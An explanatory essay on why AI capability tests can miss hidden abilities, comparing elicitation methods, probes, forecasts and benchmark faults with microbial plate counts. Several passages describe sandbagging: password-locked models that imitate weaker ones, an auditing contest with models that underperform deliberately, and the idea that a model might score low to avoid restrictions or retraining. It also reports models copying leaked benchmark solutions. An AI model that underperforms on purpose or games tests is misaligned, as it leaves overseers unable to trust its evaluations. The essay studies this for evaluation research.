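An evaluator who suspects a hidden ability can fine-tune the model on a few correct examples and see whether its score on other problems jumps. To find out how often this works, researchers need models with a hidden ability of known size. A microbiologist can check a counting method similarly, by adding a known number of cells to a sample. If 1,000 added cells produce 900 extra colonies, the method recovers 90% of cells of that kind.

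Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did the equivalent for language models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows how much ability is hidden, so researchers can measure how much of it a method recovers without the password.

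Fine-tuning worked well when the training examples were good. On programming, mathematics and explaining mistakes in code, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice knowledge test required a few hundred. Examples from one subject usually unlocked other subjects too, even when each had its own password.

Weaker examples recovered less of the hidden ability. When the examples came from an older model, Llama 7B, the locked model scored higher than Llama but lower than it did with the password, however many examples the researchers used. This matters most for skills beyond those of human experts, because nobody can write good examples of them.

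An evaluator who can recognise a correct answer but cannot write one can use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and training reinforces the correct ones. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It worked less well on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak model, because the locked model then produced few correct answers to reinforce.

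In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering. Steering pushes a model's behaviour in a chosen direction by adding a fixed set of numbers to its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. The team tested password-locked models and a second kind they had designed to be harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds, while steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it from the harder kind. Fine-tuning worked best overall.

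Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues also gained little from steering in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). They told Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on 1,000 four-option questions, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy with one type of direction and at most 25% with another, while a short addition to the prompt recovered 83%. One of the more effective directions was associated with Japanese emoticons. Even the best steering result raised accuracy only to about 26%, and random guessing would give 25%, so steering may only have stopped the model from avoiding the right answers, without recovering any knowledge.

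Methods that recover planted abilities may not recover natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password-locked model can follow a simple rule, whereas a natural ability might depend on the context in more complicated ways. They also trained their models specifically to give the strong answers, which may have made those answers unusually easy to recover. In a small experiment, models that learned the lock during their original training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned it afterwards.

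*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes a related criticism, that success on an easily unlocked model shows only that the lock was weak. A laboratory that adds *E. coli* to its samples runs a similar risk of making the test too easy, because *E. coli* tolerates peroxide levels that stop most of the bacteria in pond water from forming colonies. The opposite error is also possible, because even a perfect method will find nothing if the locking process destroyed the ability.

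Fine-tuning can also raise the score of a model that was not trained to underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the underperforming models to full performance, but it sometimes raised the normal models' scores too, either by revealing an ability they already had or by teaching them a new one.

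Some models can score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer might train a model to do this before an outside audit, or a model that recognises a test might do it to avoid restrictions or retraining. In the contest, the second team could not reliably distinguish the underperforming models from the normal ones. Researchers induced the low scores in these experiments, so the results do not show how often models sandbag in ordinary tests. But the possibility makes a low score harder to interpret, and a larger token budget would not help if the model is failing deliberately.

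### Reading a model's hidden states

Probes come closer to the microscope because they do not require the model to give a correct answer. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from the hidden states, such as whether a statement is true. The researcher collects examples with known labels, runs the model on them and records a hidden state $h$ for each. Training then finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best predict the labels:

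$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

A probe reads a model's hidden states without changing the model. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), work with probes has shown that these states contain information that does not appear in the model's next-token predictions. *LUMOS* (2026) uses a probe that separates correct from incorrect answers to measure knowledge "independent of the model's final output". *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that models represent whether a mathematics problem is solvable separately from whether they will say it is.

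*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that probes classified users' requests much more accurately than the models' own answers did. The study tested whether four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters register three properties of a request: whether it requires outside information, whether that information must be processed, and whether an outside system must be changed, such as by making a booking. The researchers trained probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 others. The probes got all three properties right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests. When asked to classify the requests, with four worked examples in the prompt, the same models got 54% to 69% right.

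Choo and colleagues warn that this gap applies only to the prompt they used, and that another prompt or further training might have drawn out the same information. They also found that simple classifiers given only the words of the requests, without the models' hidden states, scored 83% to 86%. Much of the probes' advantage over the models may therefore come from having 1,600 training examples instead of four.

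The probes picked up on more than the wording of requests. On 220 requests with misleading words, they scored 58% to 62%, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. One of these requests described a report titled "Current Stock" that listed 44 cables, then asked how many cables it listed. The title suggests checking current inventory, but the answer is already in the request. However, these probes detect what a request requires, not whether the model can do it. A probe may detect that a request involves booking a flight even when the model cannot book one.

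Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced where such information gets lost. They gave a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logic problems, each with a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model answered yes every time, and half of the conclusions were valid, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But a probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.964, where guessing would score 0.5.

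The model chooses between yes and no by comparing the scores it gives to the two words. Subtracting one score from the other gives a margin,

$$m = s_{\text{yes}} - s_{\text{no}}$$

and the model answers yes whenever $m$ is above zero. Here every margin was above zero, but the valid conclusions tended to have larger ones. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 6 and 5, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. The model will call all four valid, but moving the cut-off from 0 to 4 makes every answer correct. Villuri and colleagues chose a new cut-off using 29 types of logical argument, tested it on a thirtieth, and repeated this for every type. They also tried two ordinary ways of improving the answers.

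| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 50.0% |
| Plain question with a new cut-off | 81.0% |
| Four worked examples in the prompt | 81.4% |
| Written reasoning before the answer | 90.2% |
| Probe | 89.8% |

An evaluator who let the model reason in writing would have found about as much ability as the probe did. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the margins alone ranked the conclusions almost as well as a probe did. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier research called hidden knowledge already appears in the scores a model gives to its possible answers. They tested only small models on artificial problems, so the results might differ for larger models or more natural tasks.

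Probes can also indicate an ability that isn't there. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, so that nobody could judge whether the conclusion followed, a probe still scored 0.817. It had apparently learned to recognise implausible sentences. In a second experiment, models wrote their own conclusions. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted which conclusions were correct at least as well as the probes did, because the models often failed by writing fragments.

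The method can miss abilities too. In another task, an ant moved around a grid and the small Qwen model had to say whether a stated final position was correct. With four to six moves, the probe scored 0.58, only slightly better than guessing. This suggests that the model did not work out the position silently. The model might still be able to do so by writing down each step, but a probe applied before it writes anything cannot detect that ability. Training a probe also requires labelled examples, so the evaluator must already know which property to look for.

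### New tests of old models

Evaluators can also retest a model with newer methods. Since the model has not changed, any improvement on the same problems that is too large to be chance must come from the new methods. The 2022 experiments with step-by-step prompts worked this way.

McFadyen and colleagues' study of token budgets included several older models, such as OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 and Claude Opus 4 from May 2025. They ran only part of most benchmarks, so their scores are not directly comparable with published ones. They measured the gain from extra tokens within their own runs. According to Starace, METR treats its published time horizons as lower bounds because better elicitation can greatly improve performance.

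In a more demanding version, researchers would give the best model from 18 months ago every current method and compare it with today's models. If it matched them, the old tests had missed much of what it could do. If it fell short, the remaining gap could be new ability, but the old model might also need methods that nobody has tried. Techniques developed for new models do not always suit older ones, and step-by-step prompts did not help the smallest models of 2022.

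New methods can also make an old model look more capable than it is. A scaffold with web access may let it find published solutions, as the DeepSeek and Qwen models did on GitHub. Even a sound retest comes too late for any decision that relied on the first score.

### Forecasts from cheap runs

A forecast could give a warning earlier and with fewer attempts. An evaluator might estimate a model's success rate $p$ on a problem from ten attempts, then use $1 - (1 - p)^{500}$ to predict its chance of at least one success in 500. Suppose the true value of $p$ is 1%. The model then has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. But there is a 90% chance that all ten trial attempts fail, which makes both the estimate of $p$ and the forecast zero. If one of the ten succeeds, the estimate is 10% and the forecast is nearly 100%. Averaged over many sets of ten attempts, the forecast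 is only about 10%.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) demonstrates this bias with simulations and uses a better formula. If $c$ of $n$ attempts succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

This removes the bias, but it cannot estimate success over more than the $n$ attempts already made. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the harder task of predicting success over as many as 1,000 attempts from an average of 1 to 100 attempts per problem. It checks the forecasts against 10,000 separate attempts at each problem. Such a check can show that a forecast is accurate for one prompt and scaffold, but not whether another prompt would do better.

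Other forecasts start from easier tests. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) selects simple questions whose scores predict how well a model will do on long tasks with tools. It reports predictions as good as those from running part of the long benchmark, at about a hundredth of the cost. However, an accurate forecast of the usual score will still miss any ability that the long benchmark's usual protocol fails to bring out.

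*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that giving models hints of varying strength improves forecasts of how they will score without hints. Hints can help because two models that both score zero on a hard problem may perform differently when given part of the solution. The evidence comes from five model families, only one of which was a series of different sizes trained on the same data recipe, so it is unclear how much of the forecasting error comes from the method.

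A forecast based on a curve can also predict a limit that does not exist. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) finds that, with standard scaffolds, letting a model use its tools more often soon stops improving its scores. Scores improved further when the software made the model aware of how much of its budget remained. A forecast based on the first curve would have missed that improvement.

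### Attempts to estimate a total

Ecologists use the number of species they have seen only once or twice to estimate how many they have missed. If a sample contains many such species, many more are probably still unseen. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied this idea to the mathematical theorems a model can name. They asked each of nine models for 20 theorems, repeated the request 30,000 times and checked the names against reference sources.

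Let $n_1$ be the number of theorems that appeared once, $n_2$ the number that appeared twice, and so on. If each theorem turns up at random at its own steady rate, asking the same number of times again should produce about

$$n_1 - n_2 + n_3 - n_4 + \dots$$

new theorems. With 200 theorems seen once, 80 seen twice, 30 seen three times and 10 seen four times, that would be 140. Li and colleagues wanted to predict the result of asking 100 times as often. The simple formula is useless at that distance because it multiplies $n_1$ by 100, $n_2$ by 10,000 and $n_3$ by a million, so small chance variations swamp the answer. They used a smoothed version that reduces these weights.

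GPT-4o named fewer theorems than the older GPT-3.5 (702 versus 868) but seemed to know more, with an estimated total of 1,189 versus 1,064. The estimates closely matched real counts when the researchers held back part of the data, but those checks covered at most three times as many further requests, not 100 times as many.

The totals also depend on the prompt, since clearer instructions and longer lists raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. The method estimated about 201 known theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 1,331 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The small model is very unlikely to know six times as many theorems as Claude. More plausibly, Claude kept naming the same famous ones. The method estimates only what the same prompt would eventually produce, much as spreading more of a sample on the same medium would reveal only the microbes that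 can grow on it.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how many facts from a fixed list of 2,150, taken from Wikipedia, each of 13 models had stored. For each fact, the researchers gave the model the original text up to the point where the answer appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either task were correct.

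The test for counting a fact as known was stricter, because the model had to answer four questions without the surrounding text, two in each direction. For example, it had to say both where the band Oasis played its first show and which famous band played its first show at the Boardwalk club.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts on the list with thinking switched off, and 11% to 12% with it on. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models built to use it had stored but could not recall directly. It recovered far fewer of the facts that these models did not seem to have stored, which suggests that it mainly helps models retrieve what they already contain.

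This comes closer to a total than any of the other methods, but the first measurement is still a test with a prompt. A model may fail it because the fact is stored in a form that the original text does not bring out, and a model may sometimes pass by guessing the answer from the context. The scoring rules also widen the gap between stored and known facts, because a fact counts as stored after one success out of two but as known only after four out of four. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each of the four questions would pass all four only 75% of the time.

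A direct count also uses nearly the same unit as a plate count, so microbiologists can say that 5,000 colonies grew from a million cells. Evaluators have no agreed unit for ability in general, and they cannot convert a probe score of 0.96 into a number of missing skills. A DNA stain marks almost any cell, whatever its species, while a probe detects one property the researcher has chosen.

Only password-locked models have a known total, because the researchers hid the ability themselves. For a list of facts, the length of the list sets an upper limit but does not show how many of the facts a model contains. For hacking or scientific research, evaluators can compare a score only with the best result anyone has obtained from the same model, so the true shortfall may be larger than the one they calculate.

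## When does a failed test show that an ability is absent?

An evaluator can learn from a failure without knowing everything a model can do. A failed test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability if a model with that ability would probably have passed. *Missing data as data* gives the everyday example of a city survey. If 99% of residents answer and none reports a burglary, burglary must at least be rare there. If only 10% answer, the same result is much weaker evidence.

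### What one failure is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into a calculation. Let $p$ be the evaluator's probability, before the test, that the model has the ability. Let $d$ be the chance that the test detects the ability in a model that has it, and assume that a model without the ability always fails. After one failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

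$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose that, before testing, an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has an ability. Of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the ability and 700 would not. If the test detects the ability 20% of the time, 240 of the 300 will fail along with all 700 others, so 240 of the 940 failing models (26%) have the ability. A failure should therefore barely change the evaluator's estimate. If the test detects the ability 95% of the time, only 15 of the 300 will fail, so 15 of the 715 failing models (2%) have it, and the evaluator can be almost sure that a model that fails lacks the ability.

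The starting probability also matters. If an evaluator starts at 80%, perhaps because a similar model had the ability, a failure on the better test still leaves a 17% chance that the ability is present.

Outside experiments with password-locked models, the detection rate is usually unknown, but evaluators can look for signs that it is low. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network's guide for evaluators, suggests trying a few questions first to see whether the results roughly match published scores. They might not match if the company hosting the model runs it in a degraded form, for instance with its internal numbers rounded to save memory.

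The guide also advises reading the records of failed runs. A model that misread the instructions, broke the answer format or refused the task might have failed even if it had the ability.

### Repeated attempts and the rule of three

A model may have an ability but succeed only occasionally. If it solves a task 2% of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1 - 0.98^n$, which is about 10% for five attempts and 87% for 100.

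An evaluator who has seen no successes can also work backwards. A model with success rate $s$ fails $n$ independent attempts in a row with probability $(1-s)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $s$ gives approximately

$$s = \frac{3}{n}$$

Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out a death rate above 3%, but not one of 2%. The rule is less accurate for samples of 30 or fewer, so the first row of the table uses the exact formula.

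| Attempts, all failed | Chance of at least one success at a 2% rate | Probability of a 2% ability, starting from 30% | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 28% | 45% |
| 30 | 45% | 19% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 5% | 3% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 1% |

McFadyen and colleagues used five attempts per task under each set of conditions. Five attempts are enough to estimate an average over many tasks, but far too few to show that a model cannot solve a particular task.

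All of these figures assume that attempts are independent, and in practice they often aren't. Suppose half of all prompts are unsuitable, so the model never succeeds with them, and it succeeds on 4% of attempts with the rest. The average success rate is still 2%, but 100 attempts with one randomly chosen prompt now have only a 49% chance of producing at least one success. Ten attempts with each of ten unrelated prompts have an 84% chance. An evaluator with a fixed number of attempts should therefore vary the conditions as well as repeat them, though even that may not help if the model is failing on purpose.

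*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes a similar point about drug trials that report no harm. It recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients.

### Can anyone refute a hidden ability?

If a model fails with every prompt anyone has tried, another prompt might still work. No finite series of tests covers all possible conditions, so failures can't disprove the claim that the model would succeed under some conditions, or prove that it would fail under all of them. A single success, however, would refute the claim that it would fail under all conditions.

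Evaluators can avoid both problems by claiming only that a model failed under stated conditions and with a stated amount of effort. For example, they might report that a model never found a certain security flaw in 300 attempts, with 10 million tokens per attempt, a command line, and two weeks of prompt writing by an expert. Another team can repeat that test, and frequent successes under the same conditions would show that the report was wrong.

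A limited claim is often enough for a decision about safeguards. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's abilities to different groups who might misuse it, based on their technical skill, expert knowledge and access to computing. A developer worried about amateurs needs to know what an amateur could get from the model. Ruling out misuse by a government requires a search that uses far more resources.

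Repeated failures should also make someone who believes in a hidden ability less confident. If they put the chance that it exists at 30% and expected it to succeed in 2% of attempts, 100 independent failures should lower their estimate to about 5%. They can keep their estimate at 28% by assuming a success rate of only 0.1%, but they are then claiming a much less useful ability, one that matters mainly for tasks such as hacking, where a rare success is easy to recognise.

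Belief should fall more slowly if the failed attempts were all alike, as most of the entries in the Ancient Greek challenge were.

### Is the score still rising?

If extra time or computing keeps raising a model's score, a low score under the original limit does not show that the ability is absent. When a score is still rising at the end of a test, AISI treats it as a lower bound.

*AutoDataBench* (2026) gives an example of this check. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can write training data for other models, and the agents scored poorly with a 45-minute limit. To find out whether they lacked the ability or the time, the researchers gave one model, Kimi K3, 180 minutes on the same 24 starting tasks. Its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. On tasks based on Terminal-Bench, where it had done worst, its score rose from 0.06 to 0.44. An evaluator who had seen only the first result might have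 concluded that the model could hardly do this work.

When the score does not clearly rise, the evaluator needs to know how large an improvement the test could have missed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) doubled the spending cap for DeepSeek V4 Flash on a set of hacking tasks from $2.10 to $4.20 per attempt. The score rose by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.9 to +6.9, so a large gain is unlikely but a moderate one is possible. The result also depends on the starting cap, since the same model had gained 10.3 points when it was allowed to spend more than $0.80.

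A flat curve can also mean that the model is using the extra computation badly. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) describes an agent that generates several plans and possible actions before choosing what to do on a website. Generating eight times as many candidates lowered its success rate on one benchmark from 83.3% to 80.6%. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that curves may also stay flat because every task is so hard that the model almost never reaches a correct answer. The model might still be making progress on these tasks, but a pass-or-fail score would not record it.

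The level at which a curve flattens therefore helps explain why it flattened. On the simulated company network, McFadyen and colleagues found that both the oldest and the newest model they tested had stopped improving. They think Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing most of the steps. They caution that even in these cases, weak growth is a property of their protocol.

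### Passing without the ability

The calculations so far have assumed that a model without the ability always fails. If such a model can sometimes pass, a success is weaker evidence too. Suppose again that the starting probability is 30% and that a test detects the ability 95% of the time. If 1% of models without the ability also pass, a success raises the probability to 98%. If 20% of them pass, a success raises it only to 67%.

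A model can pass a test without having the ability if its training data included the answers. SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading test of programming ability, has 500 problems from public software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from a later version of the software.

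OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5 knew the answers and might have given them away, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The exercise is convincing evidence that the models had seen some solutions, but it does not show how many points this added to their scores.

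Models can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Cutting off internet access and removing old project files can prevent this. To guard against memorised answers, testers usually keep the questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that process both images and text.

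A test may also provide help that users would not have, such as feedback from a source that knows the answer to an expert-level question. A capture-the-flag challenge also reveals that there is something to find, while a real attacker may search a system that has no usable flaw.

### Faulty tests in both directions

Scoring faults can make a benchmark both too harsh and too generous. OpenAI had experienced engineers review the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required a particular function name that was not in the description, and others checked for features that the description did not mention, so a model could write a good fix and still fail.

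The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. It comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. That is still higher than the 5% to 10% estimated by the research group Epoch AI.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 (27%) of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, and human engineers found 249 (34%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports a separate audit in which a smaller share of the tasks, 15% to 24%, were unsolvable as written.

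Most of the faults OpenAI found would make tests reject good work, but some tests were so incomplete that an unfinished fix could pass. The engineers chose incomplete tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

The best model had passed 587 of the 731 tasks, or 80.3%. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have written incomplete fixes that the tests accepted, or it may have guessed or remembered requirements that the prompt left out.

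These faults also affect the evidence on computing budgets. McFadyen and colleagues' six models averaged 67% on a sample of 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and a larger budget hardly raised their scores. If about 30 of those tasks were broken, the models may have had few solvable tasks left. Scores can therefore level off because a benchmark has too few solvable tasks, even if the models could make good use of more computing.

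### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewers

A patch that nobody would accept can still pass sound tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 problems in three projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

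The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had previously accepted. This time they accepted only 68%, so a good patch had a considerable chance of rejection. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the automatic tests. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the code or did not fix the original fault.

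METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no reviewer comments, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work. METR thinks better prompting and elicitation could solve many of the problems. Researchers could test this by giving the models the project's conventions and one round of comments, then sending the new patches to the same maintainers. Until someone does, the result is good evidence that the benchmark overstated how much usable work these models produced, but weak evidence about the best they could have done.

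METR's study appears to conflict with OpenAI's audit on how often the tests reject good work. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, across 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But METR's sample was small, and OpenAI had chosen problems that a strong model kept failing. A patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong for another reason, and a maintainer would then reject it too.

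### What the proposed standards would fix

The AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol, a 2025 checklist, is mainly a way to make failed tests more informative. Researchers start with a baseline and a small pilot study, look for obvious breakdowns, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the known prompting techniques. They also record experiments that did not help, so that colleagues do not repeat them. These steps should raise the detection rate and produce a list of what a failed search covered. The list cannot include techniques nobody has thought of, and the institute says the more intuitive parts of the work are still evolving.

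The International Network's guide adds preregistration, in which evaluators decide on their experiments before testing the model so that they cannot choose afterwards which conditions count. The guide does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives no rule for how much to conclude from a score of zero. Both the guide and the draft NIST guidance it builds on are voluntary.

AISI wants evaluators to publish curves that show how success changes with the token budget, and it is trying to define "minimum informative budgets". A budget would be large enough once raising it further no longer let the model solve harder tasks. Evaluators could then distinguish a weak model from a test that stopped too soon.

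Testers might be able to estimate the necessary token budget in advance. In hacking and software tasks, AISI finds that the number of tokens needed grows roughly as the human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. If one-hour tasks needed a million tokens, a 20-hour task would need about 8 to 20 million. The estimate is rough because individual tasks vary widely, and the relationship may not hold in other fields.

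A minimum budget would not correct a poor scaffold, a leaked answer or a faulty test. It might make a bad protocol look adequate, because a model with the wrong tools can stop improving early. Publishing the whole curve reduces this risk, since readers can see the score at which the model stopped improving.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item reporting checklist, because they found settings missing from published papers. They designed it for studies that try an existing model on a practical task, which the reporting standards for clinical trials and medical prediction models do not cover. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues offer a similar tool for their field in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*.

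If journals enforced VERSIO-AI, as Gringras and Salahshoor recommend, a reader could see that "AI fails at diagnosis" meant that one older model failed with its reasoning mode off and no web search. Other researchers would know which conditions to change. But a paper could complete all 13 items and still describe a poor test, because the checklist covers only what is reported. Someone would have to rerun the test with different settings to see whether the result changed.

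## Where does the comparison between microbes and models hold, and where does it fail?

A standard plate misses most of the microbes in many natural samples, and someone who knows this may suspect that a standard AI test misses a good deal too. Written out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. A test with fixed conditions detects only what succeeds under those conditions.
2. The microbes that fail on a standard plate are not a random selection of those in the sample.
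3. When microbiologists changed the conditions, they grew many microbes that standard plates had missed.
4. Routine AI tests also have fixed conditions.
5. Routine AI tests therefore probably miss abilities that models have.

Nobody seems to have published this argument, though the anomaly has come up in other debates, including one about Mars. Some people assume that scientists could easily tell native Martian microbes from ones carried there by accident. *Microbial Dark Matter and the Search for Life on Earth* (Cegłowski, 2026) links this assumption to the question of what kinds of life biologists can identify even on Earth.

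Microbiologists call unclassified microbial DNA "biological dark matter", a comparison borrowed from physics. In *Biology's Dark Matter*, Vanderstraeten and Searle (2025) say the name carries over the rhetorical power of the physicists' term. A comparison can make an idea more persuasive without adding evidence for it, so each step of the argument about AI tests needs checking.

### What an argument from analogy needs

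According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an argument by analogy has this general form: two things are alike in some known ways, one has a further feature, and so the other plausibly has it too. Here, the plate count misses many of the microbes in a sample, so tests of AI models plausibly miss many of their capabilities. Philosophers call the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy.

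Subtracting the number of differences from the number of similarities does not show how strong such an argument is. In the encyclopedia's example, researchers found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might support simple life. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, yet the ancient planet was probably more favourable to life. The extra similarity is the cold, which weakens the argument because cold makes life harder.

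The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes two tests for an analogy instead of counting similarities. First, in the better-known case, the shared features must be clearly connected to the further feature being inferred. Second, no critical difference between the cases may stop that connection from holding in the other one. Mary Hesse, an earlier philosopher of science, required the connection to be causal.

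The plate count case meets both Bartha's and Hesse's requirements for a connection. Measured doses of peroxide lowered colony counts, and clumping gel beads together raised yields almost ninefold in the same medium, so culture conditions caused some of the failures to grow. Without experiments like these, we couldn't rule out that all the missing cells were dead, and the anomaly would be no evidence against fixed protocols. Whether there is a critical difference between microbes and models depends on the details of both cases.

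### How well the premises hold up

A test with fixed conditions can detect only what succeeds under them, but it does not necessarily miss much. Microbiologists have grown 70% or more of the cells in some samples from the gut and from marine sediment, and larger token budgets barely raised models' scores on HealthBench.

More importantly, the failures are systematic. If a plate lost 90% of cells at random, the colonies would still represent the sample fairly, and multiplying by ten would give the right total. But suppose a sample holds 900 free-living cells and 100 that live on particles, and that 1% of the free-living cells and 25% of those on particles form colonies. The plate will show 9 free-living colonies and 25 from particles. Microbes that make up a tenth of the sample then account for about three-quarters of the colonies, and multiplying every count by the same number can't correct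 the proportions.

A token budget can distort a comparison between models in much the same way. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 80 short tasks. With enough tokens, one would also solve 15 of 20 long tasks, while the other would solve none. If the budget runs out before either can finish a long task, both score 60 out of 100, and repeating the test will not reveal the difference between them.

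Changing the conditions recovered many missing microbes. About 25% of cells grew with newer methods, compared with 0.5% in the median experiment, although the samples differed and the organisms were mostly relatives of familiar ones. The search was slow, and Asimov Press' *Inside the Laboratory for Extraordinary Microbes* describes it as trial and error, little changed since Louis Pasteur made a liquid growth medium in 1860.

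Elicitation has had a similar reputation. In Asterisk's *Intelligence Testing*, an older interview with AI evaluators, one evaluator says it is at the "art rather than science" stage. Another is "not very" confident that an ability is absent after a long search fails to find it.

A routine AI test is most like a standard plate when it uses one prompt, default settings and a small budget. Other tests are much less like one because evaluators often change their prompts, scaffolds and budgets within months, whereas microbiologists have kept ZoBell marine agar as a standard medium for decades. The AI Security Institute deliberately searches for better test conditions. A model can also sometimes make up for missing tools. Claude Opus 5's score hardly changed when researchers removed its file-editing tools.

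Direct experiments with prompts, budgets and tools have already established that some routine tests miss abilities that some models have. The argument's premises do not support the stronger conclusion that most tests miss most abilities.

### Causes with a real counterpart

Some causes of failure on a plate have close counterparts in AI tests, and knowing the cause suggests what to change.

| Cause on the plate | Counterpart in the AI test | What they share |
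|---|---|---|
| The analyst counts colonies before slow cells have formed any | The token budget runs out before the model finishes | Success takes longer than the test allows |
| A microbe needs a partner species that the plate lacks | A model needs a command line or search tool that the test lacks | Success depends on something outside the microbe or model |
| The heated medium contains hydrogen peroxide | The test demands a restrictive answer format | The procedure itself causes the failure |

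The comparison is limited because waiting longer rarely makes a colony disappear, while a model that keeps working can do worse, as often happened on HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues' success curves don't reflect such declines, so they resemble colony counts more than ordinary use, where the final answer is usually the one that matters.

A microbe that grows with a partner still makes its own new cells, as the Asgard archaeon does when another microbe consumes its waste. A tool given to a model, however, may do part of the task itself.

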